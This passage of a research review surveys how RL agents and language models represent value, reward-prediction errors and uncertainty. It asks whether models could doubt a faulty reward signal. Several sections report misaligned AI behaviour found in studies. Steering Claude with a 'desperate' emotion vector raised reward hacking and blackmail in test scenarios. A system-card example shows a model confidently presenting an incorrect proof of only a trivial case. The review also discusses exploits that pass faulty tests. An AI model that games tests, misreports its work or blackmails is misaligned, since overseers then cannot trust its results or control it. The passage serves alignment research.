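Here Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, V*(s) is the value of the state, and the temperature τ sets how random the policy is. The formula links the policy to value only through differences. At τ = 0.1, the policy picks the better of two actions 73 percent of the time whether they are worth 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. It can therefore act equally well in both states without any record that one is far more promising. Xu and colleagues offer the formula only as a reason to look for a representation of value inside the model.

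To look for a value estimate inside an agent, a researcher can run the agent, record its activations and rewards, and train a linear probe whose outputs satisfy the temporal-difference (TD) relation between successive steps. If rewards are rare, a probe that gives every state the same value makes almost no errors, so the training objective needs a term that favors varied outputs. Also, because the probe learns from the rewards, it may compute value from information in the activations that the policy never combines in this way.

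A maze-solving agent shows how that could happen. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* describes a network that moves a mouse toward cheese, with some channels carrying the cheese's location. When the researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from a second maze, the mouse behaved much as before if the cheese was at the same coordinates in both mazes, and quite differently if it was not. The network can steer by the cheese's location, and a probe could compute an estimate of future reward from that location even though the location is not itself such an estimate.

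Some of the vocabulary in this research comes from neuroscience. Many dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, much like a TD error, and researchers have found this link in several species. The match is incomplete, since studies in rats and humans suggest that the same bursts also carry information about features of a reward that are unrelated to its value.

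### Prediction errors in Llama's choice games

Demircan and colleagues published the first evidence of TD errors inside a language model in October 2024. In their main game, a version of the two-step task from psychology, Llama 3 70B goes left or right to reach an "Apple" or an "Orange" state, which gives no reward, then goes left or right again and receives a reward. A player who considers only immediate rewards has no reason to prefer either first move, so good play requires passing value back from the second step to the first. Llama played 100 games of 30 rounds each, with random moves in the first seven rounds. It often found the best policy, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed at about chance.

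Demircan and colleagues first compared Llama's choices with those of simple learners. The best fit was Q-learning, which corrects its estimate of each action's value by a fraction of the TD error. Its negative log-likelihood was 2,729 (lower is better), compared with 2,864 for a version that ignores future rewards and 5,745 for a rule that repeats past moves.

They then trained a separate SAE for each of the model's 80 blocks on activations recorded just before Llama's choices. The training data included games in which the rewards or paths changed halfway through, because such surprises produce large TD errors. The feature that best matched the Q-learner's TD error was in block 34. It correlated with the error at r = 0.58, explaining about a third of the variance, and it jumped when the rules changed.

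Finding the best match in a large set of features is weak evidence by itself, so the interventions are more informative. Setting this one feature to zero made Llama play significantly worse and less like a Q-learner. Clamping it to a negative value also weakened the correlations with value and TD error in later blocks. As a control, Demircan and colleagues zeroed the feature in the same block that correlated least with TD error, and Llama's play remained just as consistent with Q-learning. This control is easy to pass, since a feature unrelated to TD error may have little to do with the game.

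In the second game, fifty Q-learning agents learned to cross a 5 × 5 grid, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other move. Llama read a record of each agent's moves and rewards and predicted what the agent would do next. It could have done this from patterns in the moves alone, so Demircan and colleagues also gave it the same moves with every reward replaced by +1 or −1 at random. Its predictions got worse.

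With the true rewards, some features from block 40 onward correlated with the agents' TD errors at 0.75 or more. Zeroing four of them, each in a different block, significantly reduced Llama's accuracy, while zeroing poorly correlated features from the same blocks barely changed it.

The random-reward prompts are the closest this experiment comes to a corrupt reward. Demircan and colleagues used them to show that Llama's behavior depends on the rewards in its prompt. It is a separate question whether Llama's activations also represent that the rewards are no longer related to the goal, which would be closer to doubt about the reward signal.

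The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk among named points in three clusters and predicted the next point. TD learning can also estimate how often each point will come up in the future. Llama's features matched the errors from that calculation (up to r = 0.60) much better than they matched surprise at the next point (0.18). Each point has about four neighbors, so perfect knowledge of the connections between points would give only about 25 percent accuracy. Zeroing the best-matching feature cut Llama's accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 percent.

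The TD-like features in Llama are therefore not specific to reward, and may be part of a general way of predicting several steps ahead. Demircan and colleagues also trained new SAEs for each task, so their results don't establish that the same feature is active in all three tasks. Later studies have found related signals in other models using other methods, but none of those described below repeats the two-step experiment.

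### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Xu and colleagues looked for representations of value in models that were solving problems without seeing any rewards, whereas Llama could read its rewards in the prompt. They worked mainly with versions of Qwen2.5 that other researchers had trained by RL on problems with checkable answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They use "neuron" to mean a single entry of the activation vector h.

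1. They trained a value probe, a small two-layer network that reads h at one layer and outputs an estimate V. Training minimized the squared TD errors along each solution, which are γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁) while the model is writing and r − V at the end, where r is the reward.
2. They tested the probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, by measuring how well V predicted whether the answer would be correct.
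3. They pruned the probe's inputs. For each neuron, they added up the sizes of the weights that connect it to the probe, then discarded the neurons with the smallest totals. The AUROC stayed roughly constant even with less than 1 percent of the neurons left. They call the survivors value neurons.
4. They set the top 1 percent of value neurons to zero in the language model itself, one layer at a time, and measured its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems.

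The model's accuracy was 75.2 percent without intervention. The table shows its accuracy after each intervention. Wanda is a standard method for identifying important neurons that does not use reward.

| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Neurons picked by Wanda zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
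| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 reduced accuracy on grade-school math problems from 93.0 to 52.8 percent and on science questions from 82.2 to 66.2 percent. It had little effect on factual recall, where accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one set of questions and fell by 3.0 points on another.

Xu and colleagues describe these interventions as preliminary. A few coordinates in a language model typically have far larger activations than the rest, and the value neurons may overlap with them. A probe trained on different solutions might also select different neurons. To address the first concern, they zeroed four known kinds of unusual activation or weight in layer 2. The most damaging of these interventions reduced MATH500 accuracy to 65.8 percent, compared with 37.0 percent for zeroing the value neurons. This eases the first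 concern for layer 2, but the largest drop was in layer 5. Xu and colleagues still list both concerns as open. They credit an independent preregistered replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results.

The size of the drop is a reason for caution. A model that lost only its estimate of how well it was doing should misjudge when to backtrack or stop, but it should still be able to do algebra. An accuracy of 1.2 percent suggests that the neurons also carry other information the model needs, or that zeroing them disrupts the later layers. The results on factual recall are only weak evidence against general disruption, because small disturbances that can accumulate over a long solution may not affect an answer of a few words.

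It is also unclear how much the value neurons add beyond a simple judgment of difficulty. Across four models and two benchmarks, their average AUROC before the answer was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. For the smallest model, question length predicted success better than the value neurons did. Xu and colleagues chose TD training because a probe that predicts the final reward directly can rely on fixed properties of the question, but their objective as written doesn't rule this out. With γ = 1, a probe that outputs the question's average success rate at every token has the same expected loss as one that tracks the true chance of success, because the squared changes in a correct running estimate add up to the same total on average. The evidence is stronger at the end of the response, where the AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

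To find prediction errors, Xu and colleagues divided each solution into paragraphs. At the end of each paragraph, they had the model finish the solution several times and took the share of correct endings as the value at that point. If 2 of 8 continuations succeed before a paragraph and 6 of 8 succeed after it, the paragraph's TD error is +0.5. They trained a second probe to predict these errors, using only paragraphs whose error exceeded 0.3 in either direction, and pruned it in the same way. They call the remaining neurons dopamine neurons. In their examples, the activation of neuron 1517 in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

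The probe's predictions matched the estimated errors only loosely. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between them was 0.28 averaged over all layers, and including errors as small as 0.1 lowered it to 0.15. The probe was still useful for search. When three models wrote four candidate paragraphs at each step and kept the one the probe scored highest, their average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3 percent, compared with 66.1 percent when picking a candidate at random.

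The value neurons seem to predate RL. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1 percent of neurons in the base model and in a version trained by RL. Of the neurons in either set, 28 percent were in both, compared with 0.5 percent expected by chance. This fits the earlier suggestion that a model may learn to predict reward from ordinary training on text.

### Directions for success and failure

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, searched for a single direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B. They had another model write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. They ran the conversations through Qwen and looked at the first paragraph the player wrote after working out the rule. They took Qwen's average activation after the point where the text satisfies the rule and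 subtracted the average before it.

With rules left out of the construction, this direction separated the later tokens from the earlier ones with an AUROC above 0.95. Tokens after the rule is satisfied are also simply later in the paragraph, so tests in other settings say more:

- On competition math problems, the projection onto the axis was higher when Qwen affirmed that its answer was correct, and it dropped just before Qwen changed course with a phrase such as "Wait".
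- Correct programs scored higher than corrupted ones. The difference was clear for programs with shuffled lines and smaller for programs with subtle bugs.
- Steering toward high value made Qwen backtrack less and write shorter programs with fewer comments. Steering toward low value had the opposite effects.

Jiang and colleagues ran a training experiment that bears more directly on whether value depends on the merit of a reward. They trained 50 copies of Qwen to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", over other words in a list, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The preferred word had the highest value in 21 percent of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36 percent afterwards. When they asked some of these copies to use the preferred word in the names of functions and variables, the copies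 wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they would if steered toward high value. Other words had no such effect.

Training had rewarded the word "grapefruit", and the extra confidence carried over to a programming task, where naming a variable "grapefruit" doesn't make the program better. The effect is modest, but it is what one would expect if internal value follows whatever training favors.

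Jiang and colleagues also tested a larger model that other researchers had trained to recognize a fictional evaluation company. Prompts that mentioned the company had higher internal value than ordinary prompts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model may associate evaluation with reward, or that evaluation tasks may have clearer criteria for success.

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, found a similar direction using a different method. They trained language models by RL in a maze built from emoji with no obvious pleasant or unpleasant associations. Moving onto a ruler earned a reward, moving onto a card index brought a penalty, and receipts were neutral. The models navigated using only text descriptions of the neighboring squares.

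After training, Han and colleagues took the average activation on runs that ended at the rewarded emoji and subtracted the average on all other runs. They did the same for the punished emoji. The two resulting directions were nearly opposite. Swapping the rewarded and punished emoji gave the same results, so the effect came from the reward, not the symbols.

Steering with the punishment direction made the models sound more negative, backtrack more, refuse harmless requests and report less confidence. Steering with the reward direction had the opposite effects. The axis also tracked whether answers to math and general-knowledge questions were correct, even among answers the models gave with similar confidence.

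The same steering worked on models that had never been trained in the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that RL recruited an existing direction. They call it a functional welfare axis, meaning an estimate of how well things are going relative to the system's goals, and do not claim that the model experiences anything. The conference abstract, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, adds that most of the effects persist when supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, replaces RL, so the axis is not specific to training by reward.

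Africa, in *functional-wellbeing*, independently repeated and extended the maze experiment, and reports that the representations of rewarded and punished runs again rotated into opposite directions during training. But nobody had established how closely the axis follows the amount of reward. A reader asked whether it tracks the total reward of a run and not just how the run ends. Han had not tested this but expected that it would.

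Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that such findings don't show that a model has anything like pleasure or displeasure. The activations could equally represent a preference for reaching a goal or a belief that the model has reached it. This dispute matters more for AI welfare than for the study of doubt about the reward, because none of these states is a belief about the grader.

### Emotion concepts and desperation

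Williams also reviews a 2026 study of emotion concepts by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic. They assembled short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions and recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as it read them. Each emotion's vector was the average activation on its own stories minus the average on the other emotions' stories. The main axis of variation among these vectors correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) has since looked for such vectors in open-source models.

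The pleasantness axis and the welfare axis are only weakly related. Han and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.12 between them, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. This is still more than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Steering Claude with the "desperate" emotion vector increased both reward hacking and blackmail in test scenarios. Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so unpleasantness alone does not explain the effect of "desperate".

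Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, tracks the vectors over time. Activation of the desperation vector rose when the model repeatedly failed at a task and dropped when the model hacked the test. Anthropic notes that it had seen similar patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In one example, the model had to prove an inequality that could not be proved as stated. It soon identified the problem as underspecified but still tried to find a real proof, and the desperation vector's activation rose as its attempts failed. Activation fell when the model settled on proving only a trivial case, with the free variables set to zero. The model then reworked this approach 56 times, and the desperation vector spiked again when it briefly doubted that the approach would succeed. Near the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect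 final proof.

In another example, a software tool the model needed returned no output. The vectors showed frustration peaking early and desperation building gradually over 847 attempts to get around the problem. The model wrote the comment "This is getting desperate" in its code, so the vectors may partly reflect the words it was about to produce. Anthropic cautions that the vectors respond to the emotions of any character in the text, including users and fictional people, and that they reflect the immediate context more than any lasting state.

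*Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* cites similar evidence from behavior alone. In work by Soligo and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3 acted increasingly frustrated as its answers were rejected over several turns.

Desperation behaves roughly like the inverse of expected success. It rises while success seems out of reach and falls once the model finds something that might work, legitimate or not, so the fall doesn't show that the model has identified its solution as cheating. Doubt about the reward should rise when a model turns to a hack, because a high score then stops being evidence of good work. In the inequality example, the model correctly detected that something was wrong with the task, yet the signals for hope and satisfaction rose just as it presented a false proof.

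Desperation can still accompany a faulty grader or task. If a test rejects every correct program, a model will fail repeatedly, and desperation will probably rise. Anthropic reports that signs of negative affect sometimes helped it find and fix poorly framed tasks during training. But a very hard task with a sound grader could produce the same signal.

### Why these signals are not doubt about the reward

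An agent's value estimate can be the same for a corrupt reward as for a legitimate one. Suppose an agent can write a correct program or use an exploit, and either earns a reward of 1. It starts by expecting 0 from each action and, after each attempt, raises its estimate by half the TD error, which here is the reward minus the current estimate. For both actions, the estimate goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the TD errors are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The estimates match because the calculation uses only the reward received, not how the agent earned it.

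The experiments on language models could hardly have distinguished expecting a high score from expecting to be correct, because their rewards were mostly accurate. Apart from the random-reward control, Llama's prompts recorded the real payoffs. Xu and colleagues defined reward as a correct answer. In the maze, reaching the rewarded emoji was the whole task, so there was no separate intended reward that the score could misrepresent. A direction that predicts success in these settings might represent "this will score well", "this is correct" or a mixture of the two.

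The two meanings give different results when the grader is wrong. The table shows four programs written by an agent that knows exactly how its tests will behave.

| Program | Expected proxy reward | TD error when the result arrives | Expected intended reward | Doubt about the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the tests pass it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| An exploit, and the tests pass it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
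| Correct, but a faulty test rejects it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, and the tests reject it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither expected proxy reward nor TD error separates the first two programs, so a signal that matched either one could not be doubt.

Having both expectations helps, but it isn't always enough. Let a be the probability that the grader accepts a wrong answer in this case, and b the probability that it rejects a right one. Then

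expected proxy reward − expected intended reward = a − b

doubt about the reward = a + b

If the grader never rejects correct work, b is 0 and the difference between predicted acceptance and judged correctness equals the probability that the reward is wrong. Comparing the two can therefore work well for reward hacks. But if a and b are both 0.1, the two expectations are equal even though the reward has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, so a probe that subtracts one from the other would output zero.

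It isn't clear whether the directions found so far would follow the proxy reward or the intended reward when the two differ. The value axis and the welfare axis both tend to be higher for correct answers, which might mean they follow the model's own judgment of its work. But the value axis also rose for an arbitrary word after training had favored it. Researchers could test which reward each axis follows by measuring both axes on the four kinds of program in the table. An axis that is high for both kinds that pass would be following the proxy reward, and one that is high for both correct kinds would be following the intended reward.

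## Uncertainty about the outcome and uncertainty about the feedback

Agents and language models compute several kinds of uncertainty, including doubt about the reward. Papers use "confidence" for at least three estimates: how little the return is likely to vary, how likely the model's own answer is to be right, and how reliable the source of its feedback is. The table separates them for a coding agent that earns 1 if its tests pass and 0 if they fail. Spread is the standard deviation of the reward.

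| Situation | Spread in the reward | Chance that the answer is wrong | Chance that the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly correct program, sound tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Program with an even chance of being correct, sound tests | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Certainly correct program, tests that pass or fail at random | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Certainly wrong program, tests that will pass it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
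| Certainly correct program, tests that will reject it | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reward has the same spread in the second and third rows, but for different reasons. The agent should doubt its program in one row and its tests in the other. In the last two rows, the reward has no spread but is still certain to be wrong.

### Agents that learn a distribution of returns

An ordinary critic outputs one number, the average return it expects. In distributional reinforcement learning, the network describes the whole range of possible returns. The learning rule resembles TD learning but applies to random quantities. The return Z from taking action a in state s should have the same distribution as the next reward plus the discounted return from what follows:

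Z(s, a) ≡ R + γZ(s′, a′)

One common version estimates a fixed set of percentiles. The estimate of the 90th percentile rises whenever a sampled return is above it and falls by one-ninth as much whenever a return is below it. These steps balance when one return in ten is above the estimate.

An agent that learns a distribution over returns can tell a safe 0.5 from a gamble between 0 and 1, which helps if it should avoid risk. But it treats every reward it receives as correct, so it has almost no uncertainty about an exploit that always works. In Everitt and colleagues' boat race, for example, circling the lagoon scores well on every lap, so the learned distribution would be narrow and centred on a high return. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, notes that distributional methods are designed to model returns, not to prevent reward hacking.

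### Agents that learn the odds within a game

Some agents learn about rewards without changing their weights. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory state from step to step, on large numbers of short games. In one type of game, two slot machines each pay out with a fixed probability. The network sees its last action and the reward that followed, and after 20 rounds it starts afresh with new probabilities. Its weights don't change during a game, so it must store whatever it learns about the machines in its memory state.

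A perfect player of this game needs to remember only each machine's wins and losses. If every payout probability is equally likely at the start, the estimated payout probability after w wins and l losses is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2). This is 0.67 after one win and no losses, and also after 11 wins and 5 losses, but the second estimate should move much less after the next result.

To see whether the networks stored similar records, Mikulik and colleagues trained another network to translate each network's memory states into the perfect player's. The translation closely preserved the original network's predictions or, in the slot-machine games, its winnings. Translating in the other direction worked less well, probably because the networks also stored details that a perfect player discards, such as the order of the results.

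When translated, the memory states of untrained networks often matched the perfect player's about as well as those of trained networks did. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network gives every history a different state, from which a flexible decoder can recover the counts. The trained networks' play is therefore stronger evidence, since it was almost identical to the perfect player's. A study that decodes doubt from an agent should run the same decoder on an untrained copy.

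These networks represent uncertainty about reward, but only about how often each machine pays. The games never misreported a payout, so the networks didn't need to track whether the reports were accurate. Mikulik and colleagues set out to test the theory that a network trained to perfection on a family of games will track whatever a perfect player would need to track. This theory suggests a way to make networks represent uncertainty about the reports too. If some games included a display that misreported payouts, along with occasional verified payouts to expose it, a perfect player would also have to estimate the display's accuracy. Training would have to reward the network for true payouts while showing it only the reported ones, apart from the occasional verified ones, because a network rewarded for reported payouts would have no use for the estimate.

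### Agents with doubt built in

Designers can also give an agent a separate estimate of how uncertain its reward is. A common method is to train several value networks from different starting points and measure how much their predictions differ. The differences are usually large where the agent has little data and shrink as it gathers more. Researchers call uncertainty that more data can reduce epistemic, as opposed to aleatoric uncertainty, such as that of a fair lottery, which remains no matter how much the agent learns.

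Singha's agent combines disagreement among five value estimators, σₘ, with disagreement among three simulated human annotators, σₕ. With the paper's settings, it scores each action by

J = μ / (1 + σₘ + σₕ)

where μ is the average estimated value. An action worth 4 scores 4 if everyone agrees and 2.5 if the two disagreements add up to 0.6. The agent then picks the action with the highest score.

The main test is a grid with a goal that gives a reward of 10 and traps that give 4 but count as failures under the hidden true reward. On the smallest grid, trap visits fell from 16.2 with ordinary Q-learning to about 0 when the formula included both the value estimators' disagreement and the annotators' disagreement. The agent made 4 visits with only the value estimators' disagreement and 9 with only the annotators'. An agent that computed both but did not use them to choose actions made 13.5, so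 computing them helped little unless the agent acted on them.

This is weak evidence that such an agent can discover a bad reward, for two reasons. First, the simulated ratings reveal where the traps are. One annotator's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so the annotators disagree most where the reward is false. Second, the reported figures conflict. For the last 100 episodes on the largest grid, the paper reports 10 trap visits by the new agent in one table and 274 in another. On the smallest grid, the agent's average observed return is 9.1 and its average true return is −4.0, a difference of 13.1, but the paper reports a gap of 3.2.

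The method also assumes, as Singha states, that the reward is more likely to be wrong where the uncertainty is high. This assumption could fail if flattered raters all gave the same undeserved top score. The value estimators could also agree on a false reward, as Mohammedalamen and Bowling's reward models could. Singha acknowledges this and uses the annotators to guard against it.

A different approach estimates how often the grader errs and corrects the feedback before it reaches the policy. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer, with an image-reading model as the judge of whether they finished the task. As before, let a be the probability that the grader accepts a wrong answer and b the probability that it rejects a right one. If both are constant and known, the simplest correction replaces the reward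 r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

If a grader accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 5 percent of right ones, the corrected reward is 1.06 for a pass and −0.12 for a failure. Right answers then earn 1 on average, and wrong answers earn 0.

In GRPO, subtracting the group's average reward cancels the a in the numerator, so this version of the correction only scales up the advantages. It also treats every pass the same, whether or not the pass was deserved.

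In both approaches, researchers know where the doubt is because they built it in. In Singha's agent, it is a term in the formula for choosing actions. With corrected feedback, it is a pair of constants in the training program, and the policy may not represent any information about them.

### Probes for whether an answer is correct

Language models have no such component, but their activations often contain information about whether their answers are right. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, measured this information before and after RL. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A linear probe on layer 16, applied at the token that ends the model's reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.912 before RL and 0.982 after 100 training steps. The model's accuracy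 on a small test set rose from 28.6 to 53.5 percent.

This is a student project for a Stanford course and should be read as one. Its own table gives slightly different figures, 0.904 and 0.980. The controls are useful, though. A probe at randomly chosen tokens in the reasoning reached only 0.562, and probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance. When Yeung and Ramaswamy compared answers to the same problem, which controls for problem difficulty, the average AUROC still rose from 0.882 to 0.927. A model three times larger reached 0.974 after RL. Random directions in the activations scored as high as 0.74, so part of the signal is easy to detect in almost any direction.

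The model often gave several answers in one response. In 490 responses it started with a correct equation and ended with a wrong one. A probe trained to read the start of each answer scored these responses 0.86 on average at the first answer and 0.15 at the last. If the model still internally represented its first answer as the right one, the probe did not detect it.

Adding the probe's direction to the activations changed accuracy no more than adding a random direction did. But choosing the answer that the probe scored highest out of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9 to 67.0 percent. Using the same probe as a reward during training caused it to fail.

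It is harder to tell what the probe measures. Countdown has an exact checker, so the probe could be detecting either the model's judgment of its work or its expectation of reward, as with Xu and colleagues' value neurons. It could also be detecting something simpler, such as whether the last line of arithmetic reached the target. A model can represent all of these without representing how reliable the checker is.

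*PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) probed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multi-step tasks that require outside tools. Linear probes predicted whether a step was correct with an AUROC of about 0.9 on the GTA benchmark and about 0.77 on ToolBench. The paper then tested the probes on pairs of cases that shared the same current step but differed in whether the earlier steps contained errors. Probes on the residual stream did much worse when the earlier steps contained errors. Probes on the model's attention patterns, which show how much each token draws on earlier ones, lost less accuracy.

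To find out why, Kim and colleagues tested the probes on steps where coherence and correctness conflicted. Some steps were wrong because they fluently continued an earlier mistake, while others were right because they contradicted the earlier steps to repair it. All three residual-stream probes scored at or below chance, which means they tended to rate the continued mistakes at least as highly as the repairs. The attention probe scored well above chance, and a simple combination of the two kinds of feature had a similar score.

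Kim and colleagues conclude that the residual stream encodes whether a step fits what came before. This conclusion may be too strong. They trained the probes only on runs without earlier errors, where steps that fit are also usually correct, so a probe could do well in training by detecting either property. The residual stream could still encode correctness in another direction, and a probe trained on examples of repair might find it. The result does show that a high AUROC on ordinary runs does not guarantee that a probe detects correctness.

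This matters for doubt about the reward because an agent can suspect that a pass is undeserved only if it doubts its answer. Suppose a coding agent misreads the task at the first step and builds consistently on the mistake. Such a probe may then rate the program as good, and the agent may find nothing odd when the program passes. Test output is also part of the context. If a broken test prints that everything passed, later steps that accept the result fit the context better than steps that question it. Kim and colleagues did not test this case, but it would be easy to add to their design.

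### Uncertainty inside the grader

When the grader is a neural network, it has activations too. A reward model is usually a language model with a final layer that turns its last activation into a score, and researchers train it on pairs of responses that people have ranked. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) introduce MRMBench, a set of tasks that test whether this activation carries information about six qualities of a response, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. On the easier, two-way version of the tasks, one of the best reward models they tested, which has 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.6 percent, compared with 75.2 percent for a baseline reward model of the same size trained on open-source preference data.

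They then turned the activations into a measure of confidence:

1. For each quality, they grouped the reward model's activations on labeled examples into clusters and computed the center of each cluster.
2. For every new response during PPO training, they measured the distance from its activation to the nearest center.
3. If the distance exceeded a threshold, they left that response out of the update.

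The resulting policy beat the model it started from in 62.5 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Ordinary PPO won about 57 percent, and discarding the same number of responses at random won 54.3 percent. The random control shows that the benefit came from the choice of responses to discard. However, each win rate comes from a single training run, so a five-point difference is only suggestive.

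The uncertainty here is the reward model's. The policy doesn't receive the distance or any signal that a response was left out, so the method doesn't require the policy to represent that uncertainty. The distance also measures how unfamiliar a response is, which is related to the chance of a wrong score but not the same. A flattering answer of a kind familiar to the reward model may lie close to a center and still get too high a score.

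### Advisers whose reliability varies

The closest thing to a direct test of whether a model doubts its feedback would be to give it feedback of varying reliability and check whether it gives the unreliable feedback less weight. Most experiments use advisers or forecasters instead of graders, but the inference is much the same. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that a model can fail either by misjudging how reliable a source is or by judging correctly and then not using that judgment.

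Models seem fairly good at the first part. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models read a record of how several peers had answered earlier questions and had to identify the most reliable peer. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, most models chose correctly more than 90 percent of the time. On the harder science questions of GPQA, frontier models stayed above 85 percent, while models with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 40 to 52.5 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent. The small models improved during training.

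Using the estimate is harder. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)" to four-choice questions. They let small models reason at length before answering and sampled hundreds of answers per question to measure how far each hint moved the probabilities. In one experiment the prompt stated how often the adviser is right. If the adviser is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, Bayes' rule says that the log-odds of the suggested answer should change by

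log(3r / (1 − r))

At r = 25 percent the adviser is guessing and the change should be zero. Below that, the suggestion is evidence against the answer.

| | Change in the hint's effect as stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95% |
|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 5.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 1.46 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.40 |

Both models moved toward the suggested answer even when the prompt said that the adviser was never right. The hint "the answer is not (X)" did lower the log-odds of X, by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. So the models could use negative evidence, but they did not treat a suggestion from an adviser who is always wrong as negative evidence.

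Guo and colleagues also attributed hints to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model. These had an average effect of about +0.44, compared with at least +2 for hints from the user's dog. An answer that starts at 25 percent would rise to about 34 percent after the malicious hint and to at least 71 percent after the dog's. The models discounted the hostile source heavily, but not completely. Much of the variation depended on the question instead of the source. When matched by question and suggested answer, the effects of hints from a friend and from a dog correlated at 0.78 to 0.89.

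A small training experiment offers one possible explanation. Guo and colleagues trained a toy model on synthetic questions with two sources, one informative and one uninformative, then rewarded it equally for following either. The model became much more responsive to the uninformative source, although the informative one still had a larger effect. Guo and colleagues don't claim that Qwen and Gemma came to trust dogs this way, but the experiment shows that rewarding agreement can make a model follow a source it had learned to ignore. A designer would want a model's doubts about a source to make it follow that source less.

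Larger models have done somewhat better, at least on one task. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how often a coin lands heads. In one condition, the prompt said that a source's past reports had been accurate either 95 or 55 percent of the time, then gave that source's forecast, followed by sixteen tosses. A sensible reader would give a poor source's forecast less weight from the start, and would drop any forecast that the tosses contradicted. Of six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, only Qwen3-32B did both. Llama-3.1-8B revised the forecast when asked about the next toss, but did not revise it at all when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred.

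The sensitivity to wording is part of a broader sensitivity to how evidence is presented. Li and colleagues measured what they call the weight of a belief, the number of new observations it is worth. In the slot-machine example, the estimate after 16 plays has more weight than the estimate after one, although both are 0.67. A belief based on 64 past tosses should have a weight of 64. Across nine models with up to 397 billion parameters, the measured weight was 20 to 53 when the prompt listed the tosses one by one and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote down the counts, the weight was 58 to 67 in either format.

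Reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, since Guo and colleagues' models also reasoned before answering. But those models were much smaller, and they had to interpret an accuracy rate, while Li and colleagues' models only had to add up counts.

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) pairs a model with a reporter who tells the truth 80 percent of the time but does not disclose that rate. The model first decides whether to assess the reporter and then how much to trust them, so the experiment can distinguish ignoring a source from misjudging it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) uses pairs of histories to test whether a model relies on a partner more or less as the evidence about that partner changes. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) keeps a reliability estimate for each of six advisers in an explicit memory, so the location of the estimate is known by design,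 as it is in Singha's agent. The estimates fell as the advisers received more misleading information, but they did not match the advisers' actual accuracy.

Taken with Nik Khah's models, which often called an honest source a liar, these results suggest that current open models respond to reliability in roughly the right direction but by the wrong amount. None of the experiments told a model that its own training reward was unreliable. An adviser's hint also differs from a grader's verdict, which usually comes after the answer is final. A hint arrives while the model can still change its answer, so ignoring the source's record leads to mistakes.

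### Can reliability be decoded from the activations?

No one seems to have published an experiment that presents feedback sources of varying reliability in a model's context and then decodes that reliability from the model's activations. This is the most obvious gap in the evidence, though several studies come close in different ways.

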